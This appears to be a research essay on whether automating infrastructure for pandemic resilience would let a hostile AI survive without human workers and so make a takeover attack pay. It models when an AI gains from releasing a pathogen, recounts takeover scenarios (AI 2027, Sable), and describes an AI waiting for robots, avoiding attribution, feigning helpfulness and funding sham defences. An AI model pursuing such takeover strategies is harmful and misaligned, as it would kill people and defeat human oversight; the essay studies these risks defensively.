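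Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoid robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware. If so, better software could quickly make existing robots useful. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation are trained with about 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields. The main limit appears to be a lack of data. This gives some support to Cotra, because the software has plenty of room to improve, and some to Brooks, who describes a shortage of data about touch.

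Lee worries about repair costs at least as much as about robots' hands. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs within days. About six years before the debate, Lee went to see Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University, which were wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware needed no breakthrough. Lee attributes this to some mixture of reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins.

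Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but did not accept that anyone can predict when a robot will be durable enough to be worth mass-producing. Even with a prototype that could do everything a person can, Lee would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

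Lee and Cotra's dispute about the unwritten knowledge in chip-making was partly about whether replacing human staff would be profitable. Lee wondered why replacing a chip plant's staff would be hugely profitable if that wouldn't make the plant run faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but thought the bottleneck might be moving Taiwanese expertise to other countries. If that is right, companies might get most of the benefit from AI that advises human technicians, and would have less reason to install robots.

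The hardest question to settle may be who or what will do the last 1% of tasks. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines, which are cheaper and tougher than humanoids, and to hire people for the rest. Companies would then expand the whole system. If automation removed 99% of the labour needed to make each chip and output grew a hundredfold, the industry would employ as many people as before. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the remaining tasks. AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a very broad range of material, and she expects it to learn physical skills in a similar way.

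People disagree partly because they draw on different periods of history. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that those who expect slow change look at the last 150 years, when growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% a year despite the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change look back much further, to growth of perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and conclude that growth can speed up enormously. Cotra leans towards the second view. Lee's experience of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots suggests slower change, because progress in that field has nearly always taken longer than people expected.

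### How fast could robots multiply?

If robots could do all physical work, including building more robots, their number could grow very quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, divides this growth into three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour:** AIs guide human workers in real time, much as in the arrangement with cameras and earpieces that Lee and Cotra discussed.
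- **Fully autonomous robot factories:** robots replace the workers and build more robots.
- **Nanotechnology:** very small machines build almost anything that physics allows.

Forethought guesses that physical output might rise about tenfold in the stage of AI-directed labour. Individual workers might become twice as productive, better management might make organisations three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as office workers lost their jobs. AI would need more manual workers than before, but that would be poor evidence of safety. The workers would have less bargaining power, because almost anyone could replace one who refused to work.

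Robot factories would remove the need for those workers. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and Forethought estimates that the first doubling under full automation would take about one year. The estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 used physical capital worth about two years of its output. If it produced only new factories and machines, that stock could double in about two years. Good management by AI might make this two to four times faster, although building factories quickly would cost more.

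The other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as an average labourer on $40,000 a year, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive, especially when built in a hurry. It then shortens the estimate to about a year because AI would replace the costly human thinking that goes into making robots.

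Growth could accelerate from there. If robots follow the same learning curve as the economy as a whole, their growth rate would double after every three doublings in their number. Going from 50,000 robots to 100 million takes about eleven doublings, which would take eleven years at a steady one per year but about five and a half with this acceleration. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or days, because rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This shows that such speeds are physically possible, but it is weak evidence that anyone could build machines that match them.

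Both one-year estimates assume that AI can control a robot as well as a person controls a body. The payback calculation also assumes that the robot doesn't wear out first. Lee doubts that robots will meet either condition soon, so Forethought's figures are mainly useful for judging how fast things might go if Cotra is right about robots.

### What robots were doing in 2026

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China accounted for 59% of the installations. The number of robots in use grew by 9% to 5 million, and at that rate it would double in eight years. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year.

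That growth is steady but far from an industrial explosion. Even in South Korea, which has the highest robot density, manufacturers have 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, or about one for every nine, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). The world average is 152.

Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their number is growing much faster. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expected over 50,000 for the whole year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) used Counterpoint's later data to report about 16,000 more shipped between July and September. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for shipments in China from 14,000 at the start of the year to 50,000 by June, according to a news item on the Shanghai Stock Exchange's website (2026).

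Counts of humanoid robot shipments are not very reliable. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry study whose figure for China alone in the first half of the year was nearly twice Counterpoint's for the world. Both show rapid growth, though. If shipments started at 50,000 in 2026 and doubled every year, which is slower than they are growing now, manufacturers would have made about 13 million humanoids by the end of 2033 and 100 million by the end of 2036. The market research firm IDC (2026) is more cautious and forecasts about 510,000 a year by 2030, which means growth of roughly 80% a year.

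How long robots last could change this picture completely. If every robot broke for good after a week, the 51 million made in 2036 would leave only about a million working at any time. Shipment figures don't measure durability. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The company said that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype.

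Most humanoid robots don't yet do the kind of work the stack needs. In the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and another 19% to service and guidance, including work in unstaffed pharmacies. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. Some now work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and others have passed tests on battery lines. So far they are best suited to standard jobs such as moving materials, sorting and inspection, which are much more predictable than repairing a lithography machine or a power line.

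Lee said during the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that Lee had been wrong. By that test, the 2026 shipments support Cotra's view and suggest that a chance of less than 10% within twenty years is too low. They don't show that she is right about ten years, because her forecast also requires robots that can do varied repair work and last long enough to be worth building, and most of the robots sold in 2026 went to customers who needed neither.

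## Would pandemic automation give an AI what it needs?

Pandemic automation would give an AI only part of what it needs, but possibly the most urgent part. It wouldn't make the AI self-sufficient, because keeping a country supplied through a pandemic is a much smaller job than running an industrial civilisation without people.

Mulhall and colleagues chose a three-month planning period to give factories time to make more protective equipment, so that other people could then go back to work. They think some work may have to wait, including supplying materials and parts to vital industries. A plan like this can succeed while people still do most of the work, as long as few of them are exposed, for example because operators run a water plant from home.

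Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra defines it, could not rely on people operating machines from home, and it would have to keep going indefinitely. AIs could put off some of the work by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out eventually, and the AIs would then need more chips and power stations. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

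The longer a pandemic lasts, the closer these two standards become. A utility might get through three months on the spare parts in its warehouse. If no vaccine worked and the danger lasted five years, someone would have to make transformers, pumps and water-treatment chemicals, and later the machines that make those. A government that automated all of this would be building much of what an AI needs. The biosecurity plans described earlier don't go nearly that far.

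### Where the needs overlap

No study seems to have compared the two sets of needs function by function, so the entries below are judgements. The last column assumes that planners automate only as much as a pandemic of several months requires.

| Function | Pandemic need | AI need | Who remains in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control | Very high: one infection can remove a whole shift | Very high, from the first day | Operators at home or in separate rooms |
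| Line repair | High, as faults build up | High, within weeks or months | Repair crews |
| Water | Very high | Moderate: cooling and chip making | Remote operators, with crews for burst mains |
| Farming | Very high over a season | None, except to feed human workers | Farmers |
| Food processing | Very high: crowded indoor work | None, except to feed human workers | Plant managers and mechanics |
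| Freight | Very high: food, fuel and chemicals | High: links every stage of production | Dispatchers, loaders and mechanics |
| Telecoms | High: remote operation relies on it | High between sites, lower within one | Network operators and field technicians |
| Chip making | Low for several months | Essential within years | Existing plant staff |
| Mining | Low, apart from fuel | Essential eventually, though scrap could delay it | Existing mine staff |
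| Robot making | Low, unless the plan relies on robots | Essential before existing robots wear out | Manufacturers and their engineers |

Food is the largest mismatch, because it accounts for about 40% of the workers in Mulhall and colleagues' minimal economy, and an AI that had killed everyone would need none of them. An AI that ruled people and used their labour would still have to feed its technicians. Automated farms could help that AI by reducing the number of people it depended on.

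In the long run, an AI would need more manufacturing than a pandemic plan would keep running. Apart from makers of protective equipment, the minimal economy keeps only a tenth of the essential workers in critical manufacturing, about 180,000 people. A pandemic planner could let many factories, perhaps including chip plants, close for a few months. An AI could do that too, but it would eventually need them to reopen.

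An AI without people would badly need robots that can climb poles to repair lines, but pandemic planners have little reason to pay for them. Mulhall and colleagues think disposable N95 masks may protect people who work outdoors or alone, and they expect most telecommunications installation and repair work to involve little contact.

That leaves grid control, freight and telecommunications as the main areas where a pandemic planner and an AI would want similar things soon.

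### The least automated link

Suppose that everyone died, and that *t* is how long each essential function would go on meeting an AI's needs, including any stocks. If nothing could replace a function that failed, the whole system would last for

*T* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

Suppose power would last one day, cooling equipment three months and chips seven years (all invented figures). If automation made the power supply last ten years, the system would last three months instead of one day. Also automating the water supply would add nothing, because the cooling equipment would still fail after three months. The system could last forever only if every function renewed itself.

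Automating power and water would not make AI self-sufficient. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that no major sector of the economy, including farming, could keep producing without people.

Chip making has an especially long supply chain. According to the OECD, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), it can involve over 1,000 process steps, and some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A shortage of one input can stop production far downstream even if everything else is available.

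Even very reliable automation could fail with so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps had a 99.9% chance of running for a month without help, and failures were independent, there would be only about a 37% chance that all of them did. An AI would therefore need both machines that rarely failed and robots that could deal with unexpected faults.

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier pointed out that companies may have less incentive to automate many of the industries that supply the chip makers. If so, some obscure chemical plant could still need human workers long after chip plants could run without them. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would make it unnecessary to automate each supplier separately.

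The formula also makes the chain look more fragile than it is, because an AI could sometimes replace a missing link or do without it. It could use older chips, salvage metal instead of mining it, or move its work to a site where the cooling still worked. According to analysts quoted by Fortune (2025), using more chips can often make up for lower quality when running trained models. The argument about the least automated link is strongest for functions that an AI can neither replace nor stockpile for.

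### What if the power stayed on?

The best reason to worry about automating the power grid in particular is that electricity is an AI's most urgent need, while its chips could last for years. An automated grid could therefore give an AI time to build the parts of its supply chain that it lacked.

We have only estimates of how long a national grid would run unattended, because nobody has tested it. A detailed one appears in an online question-and-answer column, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails*. Una, an engineer who works on power plants, answered a reader's question about how long power might last in the United States and Canada during a zombie outbreak like those in films. Una considered both a sudden loss of all staff and a gradual one in which the remaining operators could prepare.

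| Type of plant | If staff vanished suddenly | If operators managed the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | 45–60 days of fuel, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Gas | Pipelines keep their pressure for 1–3 days | Possibly the most vulnerable, with little fuel on site |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more before refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

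Coal plants do badly without staff because, in Una's experience, their operators have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Some simple gas turbines need much less attention. At a plant where Una worked, they ran for three days at a time with little input beyond turning the output down at night and up in the morning.

The grid would fail sooner than its best plants, because a plant that shuts down disturbs the others. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of both countries would lose power within 24. National Geographic also expects fossil-fuel plants to shut down within 24 hours if nobody supplies them with fuel. In August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though people were trying to save the system.

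These estimates are informal, and Una's were made in the years after the 2003 blackout, when coal supplied about half of American electricity, much more than it does now. Still, an unattended grid would probably fail long before the chips did.

Decisions in control rooms account for much of the difference between a day and several months. Una's operators would cut off whole districts, run plants at lower output to save fuel, and disable less important alarms that might shut a plant down. They would also split the grid into islands so that one failure couldn't spread. In 2003, an island in western New York kept nearly 6,000 megawatts in service, enough for several one-gigawatt data centres, but it existed only because people had isolated it.

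Software that could make these decisions would be very useful in a pandemic, when a control room might have only a few healthy operators. It would also help an AI get through the first day without any operators. This is probably the clearest case of the same equipment serving both purposes.

Software alone would not keep the power on for long. At most coal plants, people use bulldozers to push the fuel onto conveyors, and storms bring down power lines, which then need repair. Demand from homes and offices would also suddenly disappear, and Mulhall and colleagues warn that transformers may fail when drastic changes in electricity use are poorly forecast. Automated control might keep the power on for weeks or months instead of hours, but an AI would need automated fuel supply and repair to keep it on for years.

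An AI might not need most of the grid. Some people argue that it would need only one working site to start from, such as a data centre beside its own nuclear plant. Companies have commercial reasons to build sites like that whatever governments do about pandemics. An AI that controlled one would gain less from pandemic automation elsewhere on the grid.

About 9% of GPUs fail in a year, according to a professor of data science quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). At a constant 9% a year, half would still work after just over seven years and 39% after ten. This roughly fits the lifetime of five to seven years that AI Impacts gives. Failure rates might rise as the chips aged, or fall if an AI ran them gently.

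Some commentators claim that AI chips last three years at most under heavy use. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Goedecke traced the claim to a social media post that quoted an anonymous source. Better evidence comes from Titan, an American supercomputer. In its best-cooled section, over 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, and was highest for the GPUs closest to the cold air.

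According to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), the Titan supercomputer had 18,688 GPUs and went through three rounds of rework in nearly seven years, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. An AI would need robots that could do such repairs, or enough spare chips to do without the repairs.

Computers can also run for years without anyone touching them. Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a container filled with dry nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. The researchers think this was mainly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump into the equipment. People monitored the servers remotely and the local grid supplied the power, so this was not a test of self-sufficiency. The servers also predate today's AI chips, which may run hotter.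 But the trial suggests that a data centre can need very little physical attention if its designers plan for that.

More efficient software could make up for failing chips. If half the chips failed every seven years and the software became twice as efficient over the same period, the number of AI copies could stay the same.

How much an AI could do with several extra years would depend on how fast its robots could build more robots. Suppose it started with 10,000 capable robots, an invented figure. If their number doubled every year, as Forethought estimates for the first doubling in a fully automated economy, there would be about 1.3 million after seven years. If they could build no replacements and a fifth of them broke each year, only about 2,100 would be left. Forethought's estimate starts from a working industrial economy, so robots scavenging in empty cities would probably take longer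 to double.

So reliable power could help an AI more than you would expect from one link among many, but only if the AI also had robots that could multiply or at least repair each other. The AI Impacts argument relies partly on an AI having to practise everything before it acts. With years of power, it could practise some of those skills afterwards, and would have less reason to wait. It could also more easily meet RAND's requirement, described in Scientific American, that an AI carry on without human support, because it would only have to do so until it found the remaining survivors, which might take years.

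### Which machines could an AI use elsewhere?

An AI could benefit from automation by using what the machines produce or by moving the machines to another job. For example, the electricity from an automated power station can run a chip plant, but the station's machines may be useless for making chips.

Remote operation gives an AI few machines that it could move from place to place. A remotely controlled valve is fixed in position, and a person still decides when to open it. But an AI with access to the same controls could take that person's place. How dangerous this is depends on the system's design, including whether workers on site can override remote commands.

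Specialised machines can replace more labour, but they're hard to use for other tasks. A robot that cuts up carcasses can't repair a transformer, and a milking machine can't mine ore. Driverless lorries are an exception, because they could carry wafers or robot parts as well as food.

Specialised machines could also provide most of the protection against disease without replacing every worker. If a crowded food plant used them to cut its staff from 1,000 to 100 (again, invented numbers), the number of pairs of workers who could infect each other would fall by 99%, from 499,500 to 4,950. People don't mix evenly, so infections wouldn't fall by exactly that much. But cutting 90% of the staff could achieve most of what a pandemic planner wants, while an AI would still be unable to run the plant without people.

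General-purpose robots are the most useful to an AI, because they could move between links. A robot that could repair any fault at a water utility might need only new training to repair machines in a chip plant or assemble other robots. If Cotra is right that such robots will do the last and most varied tasks, many links could be automated at about the same time. A link that still needed people would then be less reassuring, because the same robots might soon take it over.

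RAND researchers expect the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many contexts, but they warn that combining human-level general AI with highly mobile robots that have dexterous hands could create serious vulnerabilities throughout society. They found no straightforward way to regulate dangerous combinations of AI and robots. A planner can avoid some of the problem by choosing single-purpose machines.

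Buying general-purpose robots for a pandemic would also help their makers expand and cut costs, but the effect might be small if other customers were already buying them. An order for 50,000 robots would equal about a tenth of the 510,000 humanoids IDC forecasts for 2030. The same order in 2026 would have roughly matched that year's expected shipments.

### Why would the last few thousand workers matter most?

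A large automation programme could replace millions of workers and leave an AI almost as dependent on people as before, while a much smaller one could remove most of the safeguard. The example below uses invented headcounts for the people an AI depends on. It assumes, as before, that each person is paid $1 million a year, and adds how long it would take to replace them all with one humanoid robot each at the 2026 production rate of about 50,000 a year.

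| People needed | Annual pay | Time to make one robot for each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $30 trillion | 600 years |
| 20 million | $20 trillion | 400 years |
| 20,000 | $20 billion | About five months |
| 2,000 | $2 billion | About two weeks |

Even after the cut from 30 million people to 20 million, no AI or company could afford to pay those who remain this much, and making enough robots would take centuries at this rate. The AI would remain very dependent on human labour.

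The cut from 20,000 to 2,000 removes only 18,000 people but makes the AI much less dependent on human workers. A rich company could pay the remaining workers, and a factory could soon make enough robots to replace them if the robots were good enough. The times would shrink as production grew, but the gap between the two cases would remain.

If governments began pandemic automation now, it would mostly resemble the larger cut, because many people still work in every part of the AI production stack. Automating some jobs, such as those in food processing, would barely affect the stack, so not all pandemic automation should be treated as a step towards AI takeover.

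It also matters which workers are replaced. If the 10 million included everyone who ran and repaired the grid, an AI could gain years of electricity even though 20 million people still worked elsewhere. A project's effect also depends on when it happens, because earlier cuts reduce the number of people an AI still needs. Replacing 18,000 repair workers would hardly matter while an AI still needed 20 million other people, but it could remove most of the remaining safeguard if the AI needed only 2,000 others.

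## Would automation make a pandemic more useful to a hostile AI?

Automation could make a pandemic more useful to a hostile AI. A pandemic would leave machines intact but remove the workers who maintain them, so an AI that needs those workers has a strong reason not to cause one. Machines that could replace the workers would weaken that reason. A nuclear war would also destroy power stations and data centres, so an AI that started one would lose much of its own equipment however many robots it had.

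Cotra's ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI means that, in her view, AIs could probably outlast a "super-plague" that killed every human in early 2036.

### When would an attack pay?

Suppose an AI could either cause a pandemic or carry on as it is. Let *e* be the chance that the attack disables human society, and *s* the chance that the AI could then sustain itself. Let *W* be the value to the AI of sole control, and *B* the value of carrying on. If a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, it gains by attacking only if

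*e* × *s* × *W* > *B*.

The table uses invented values of 10 for *W* and 2 for *B*, since only their ratio matters. It shows how likely the AI must be to sustain itself before an attack is worthwhile.

| Chance that the attack disables society (*e*) | Chance of sustaining itself (*s*) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 or less | No value is high enough |

If protection kept *e* at 0.2 or less, this AI would not gain by attacking even if robots could do everything, nor would it gain if *s* was 0.2 or less, even with a pathogen that was certain to disable society. So a country with very good protection could automate more before this AI gained by attacking, while one with very little protection would depend more on the AI's need for workers to deter an attack.

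Suppose an automation programme raises *s* from 0.1 to 0.3. If *e* is 1, the expected value of attacking rises from 1 to 3, so the AI does better to attack. If the country also protects people well enough to halve *e*, the value is only 1.5, so the AI does better to carry on.

Automation can lower *e* as well as raise *s*. Households with food, water and power can stay indoors, which slows the disease and makes social collapse less likely. Machines that kept supplying isolated communities could also help them survive longer. In Scientific American, Vermeer calculated that even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. RAND thought pathogens might come closer than that to killing everyone, but saw communities that would isolate themselves as the main obstacle to extinction.

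A project makes an attack more attractive if it raises *s* by a larger factor than it lowers *e*. If it raises *s* from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, it must cut *e* by more than a third to make an attack less attractive. A machine that packs food probably makes an attack less attractive, since an AI that had killed everyone would have no use for it. Robots that can repair anything on the grid might make one more attractive. Automatic grid control is harder to judge, because the same electricity lets households stay indoors and keeps data centres running.

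The model is less reassuring about an AI with little to lose, such as one that its developers are about to replace. If *B* fell to 0.5, any *s* above 0.05 would be enough for the AI to gain from an attack that was certain to disable society.

The assumption that a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing is also too simple, because people may never find out where an outbreak came from. Suppose *e* is 0.5, and an attack that fails to disable society leaves the AI with 1.5 because nobody suspects it. The AI then gains by attacking if 5*s* + 0.75 > 2, so *s* only has to exceed 0.25 rather than 0.4. Investigators who could reliably trace an outbreak to its source would therefore help deter an AI, even if they did nothing to slow the disease.

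### Robots first, pathogen later

The best-known story of an AI using a pathogen follows the order this model would suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario, AI 2027, with Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, an American company gives a superintelligent AI almost complete autonomy by mid-2028. The AI convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

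Both countries then set up special zones for new factories, where AIs direct human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 a joint successor replaces the American and Chinese AIs, and people realise that they themselves are obsolete. The new AI waits unusually long before turning on them, because gathering more power first makes it more certain of winning. It releases biological weapons in mid-2030, once people are getting in the way of its expansion, and drones kill the survivors.

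By then both *e* and *s* are close to 1, so the AI risks very little. At a million robots a month, building one for each of 20 million workers would take 20 months, compared with 400 years at the 2026 rate. But the robots in this scenario come from an arms race and trillions of dollars of private investment, not from pandemic preparedness, so a government that had refused to automate its waterworks would have gained very little safety.

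The dates may well be wrong. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had rethought the timeline. But the order of events doesn't depend on the dates, because an AI that needs workers would have the same reason to wait for robots in 2040 as in 2030.

### Could better defences spoil the plan?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) objected that the scenario lets the leading AI become enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He accepted the scenario's pace of technology for the sake of argument, and reasoned that if medicine had cured cancer and ageing by 2029, people should also have much better ways to stop a pathogen.

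Buterin guessed that better air filtering, ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold. Telling people immediately when they are infected might cut it threefold, and strengthening their immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together that would be an 18-fold reduction, enough to make a disease die out even if each patient would otherwise have infected 15 others. Sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses could also make it hard for a pathogen to spread around the world unnoticed. These figures are rough, and they assume that most buildings have the equipment and that the effects multiply.

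Buterin says a biological war would still be extremely dangerous with these defences, but they might be enough to prevent one. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail could deter it. In the model, *e* is low and *B* is high in this case. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps lower *e* without raising *s*, because they do almost nothing to help an AI run without people.

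Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a messy war was more likely than a clean strike, and said the scenario was tidier than real history partly to keep it short. But he still thought the outlook would be grim, because even if France's power grid could resist hacking by a superintelligent AI, France would have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

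This is a serious problem for the simple model as well as for Buterin. The model treats *e* and *s* as separate, but a large number of general-purpose robots would raise both, since the same robots might repair power lines and hunt for survivors. Protection against disease would then lower *e* less than it would if the pathogen were the only threat. Specialised machines mostly avoid this drawback.

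Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone would build the defences. If all the best AIs were hostile and people trusted them, the AIs could fund many defensive projects for show while neglecting the few that would stop a takeover. Tom Davidson, a researcher who replied to the post, suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences and comparing their list with the AI's. If the AI had left out a good idea, its developers would have some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo thought that a few suspicious employees would never persuade their colleagues with evidence like this, but accepted that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

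They also disagreed about how much of a head start an attacker would need. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thought a six-month gap might not matter, because an AI takeover would take years, as would installing new infrastructure. Davidson's argument is more convincing while an AI still has to build most of the machines it needs. If people had already installed those machines, the AI could move sooner and the defenders would have less time to catch up.

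### Would the AI have to kill everyone?

An AI that wanted power might gain from an attack that killed far fewer people. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt guesses that an AI seizing and holding power would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. This excludes extinction from the AI's later industrial growth. On these figures, four fifths of the expected deaths come from cases in which some people survive. Greenblatt adds that an AI without complete control might exterminate most people after taking over, because they could still threaten it.

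Some people argue that an attack only has to leave the survivors weaker than the AI. Suppose an AI controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of everyone else's. The survivors would be left with about 0.05%, half as much as the AI, which could probably outgrow them. However, the AI would first need a small self-sufficient base, or survivors who would work for it, to keep its own share running.

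*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the second possibility with a fictional AI called Sable. In SuperSummary's retelling, Sable still depends on human technology and workers when it causes a pandemic. People need AI-designed treatments to survive, so Sable can choose whom to save, including the staff who maintain its data centres. After six months, 10% of the world's population is dead, and labour shortages have ended all resistance to automation. Factories then start building humanoid robots to replace the dead.

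Here the pandemic comes first and provides the reason to build the robots, which reverses the order in AI 2027. The simple model also misses this case. Sable could not sustain itself if everyone died, so *s* is close to zero, but a partial attack does not require it to. Suppose such an attack gave an AI a 25% chance of gaining sole control. With *W* at 10 and *B* at 2, the attack would be worth 2.5, which is more than *B*, so the AI would gain by launching it even though it still needed human workers.

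The book presents the details of its story as illustrations, not predictions. The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, calls the story science fiction and finds the overall argument urgent but poorly developed. The plan looks hard to carry out. The pandemic has to kill enough people to make governments desperate for robots, but spare enough technicians to keep the electricity on. If fear kept too many of those technicians at home, the AI would lose its electricity too.

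Pandemic-resilient automation could give the AI more room for error in such a plan, because a power grid that needs fewer workers can lose more of them and still run. But it could also leave governments less desperate, because vital services would keep running without a sudden change in who or what controls them. If robots are still some way off, as Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* suggests, an AI would have more reason to try an attack that kept workers alive than one that killed everybody.

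### Attackers who don't need the machines to keep running

A person who wants to cause mass death and has no plans for afterwards doesn't care about *s*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and senior figures at Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter warning about biological weapons derived from AI. They called for more safeguards, but Axios pointed out that it is very hard to stop people plotting such attacks, especially as open models improve and anyone can adapt them in private.

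Depending on human labour gives no protection against attackers who want destruction for its own sake, and automation that keeps survivors supplied can only reduce the damage they do. The same is true of natural pandemics, at least as far as the disease itself is concerned. The case for automation is therefore stronger when more of the danger comes from nature or from such attackers.

An AI that didn't care about surviving would also leave *s* out of the calculation and compare *B* with the value it placed on the harm itself.

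### Could a natural pandemic lead people to hand over control?

A hostile AI might not have to cause a pandemic to benefit from one. If enough control-room operators were ill, a government might let AI systems run the grid to avoid a blackout. Nobody seems to have studied whether this would happen in a natural pandemic, and the Sable story is weak evidence about it because the AI in that story causes the outbreak on purpose. AI 2027 describes a similar decision in a different emergency, in which military leaders take people out of the loop, despite their discomfort, because they fear falling behind China.

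Robots would probably play little part in a sudden handover. At the 2026 rate of production, factories worldwide would make only about 12,500 humanoids during a three-month emergency. Software is much quicker to install. A utility could give an AI access to its controls within days, perhaps before anyone had tested how to revoke it.

People could also do the physical work. A utility that had lost most of its technicians might send out volunteers wearing the cameras and earpieces that Cotra and Lee discussed. People who would normally refuse to work that way might accept it for a few months to keep the water running. Afterwards the utility would know that it could manage without its specialists, so they would have less power to stop an AI by refusing to work.

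A hostile AI that expected this could wait for an outbreak and be as helpful as possible. It would not risk anyone tracing an attack back to it, and people might be grateful. Governments would have less need to make such decisions in a hurry if utilities had already installed and tested systems that a few healthy operators could run from home.

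## Do infrastructure workers also restrain people who would misuse AI?

Infrastructure workers can restrain people who try to seize power, because a ruler's orders have no effect until somebody carries them out. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay or leak a plan, and power workers can strike. As Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out, even dictators rely on other people for military force, administration and economic output. A hostile AI would need workers mainly to keep its machines running, while a human plotter also needs people to move troops, carry messages and pay supporters.

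If AI could do this work, a plotter would need to persuade fewer people. Pandemic-resilient automation would add to the danger only to the extent that the workers it replaces now restrain plotters. Two general strikes, one against a coup and one against a lawful government, give some idea of how much restraint those workers provide.

### Berlin, 1920

On 13 March 1920, about 5,000 soldiers occupied the centre of Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. They belonged to the Ehrhardt Brigade, a volunteer unit that the government was trying to disband, and their candidate for chancellor was Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official from East Prussia. Army commanders in Berlin would not defend the government, so its leaders fled.

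Schneider's *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (2021) describes how the general strike defeated Kapp. Social Democratic leaders and the main trade unions called it on the day of the coup. By 15 March it had spread across the country, and 12 million people took part, or 2,400 for every soldier in the brigade. Trains stopped, nobody delivered the post or connected telephone calls, and no newspapers came out. Berlin also lost its electricity, gas and water, according to German History in Documents and Images.

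Kapp offered the unions a place in the new government. When their leader, Carl Legien, refused, Kapp threatened strike leaders and pickets with summary execution. Soldiers fired on strikers in several places, but the strike held, and Kapp gave up on 17 March, four days after taking Berlin.

Officials also helped to defeat the coup. Outside the eastern provinces, most would not take Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay the soldiers. These groups all refused at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell whether the power and railway workers would have defeated the coup by themselves.

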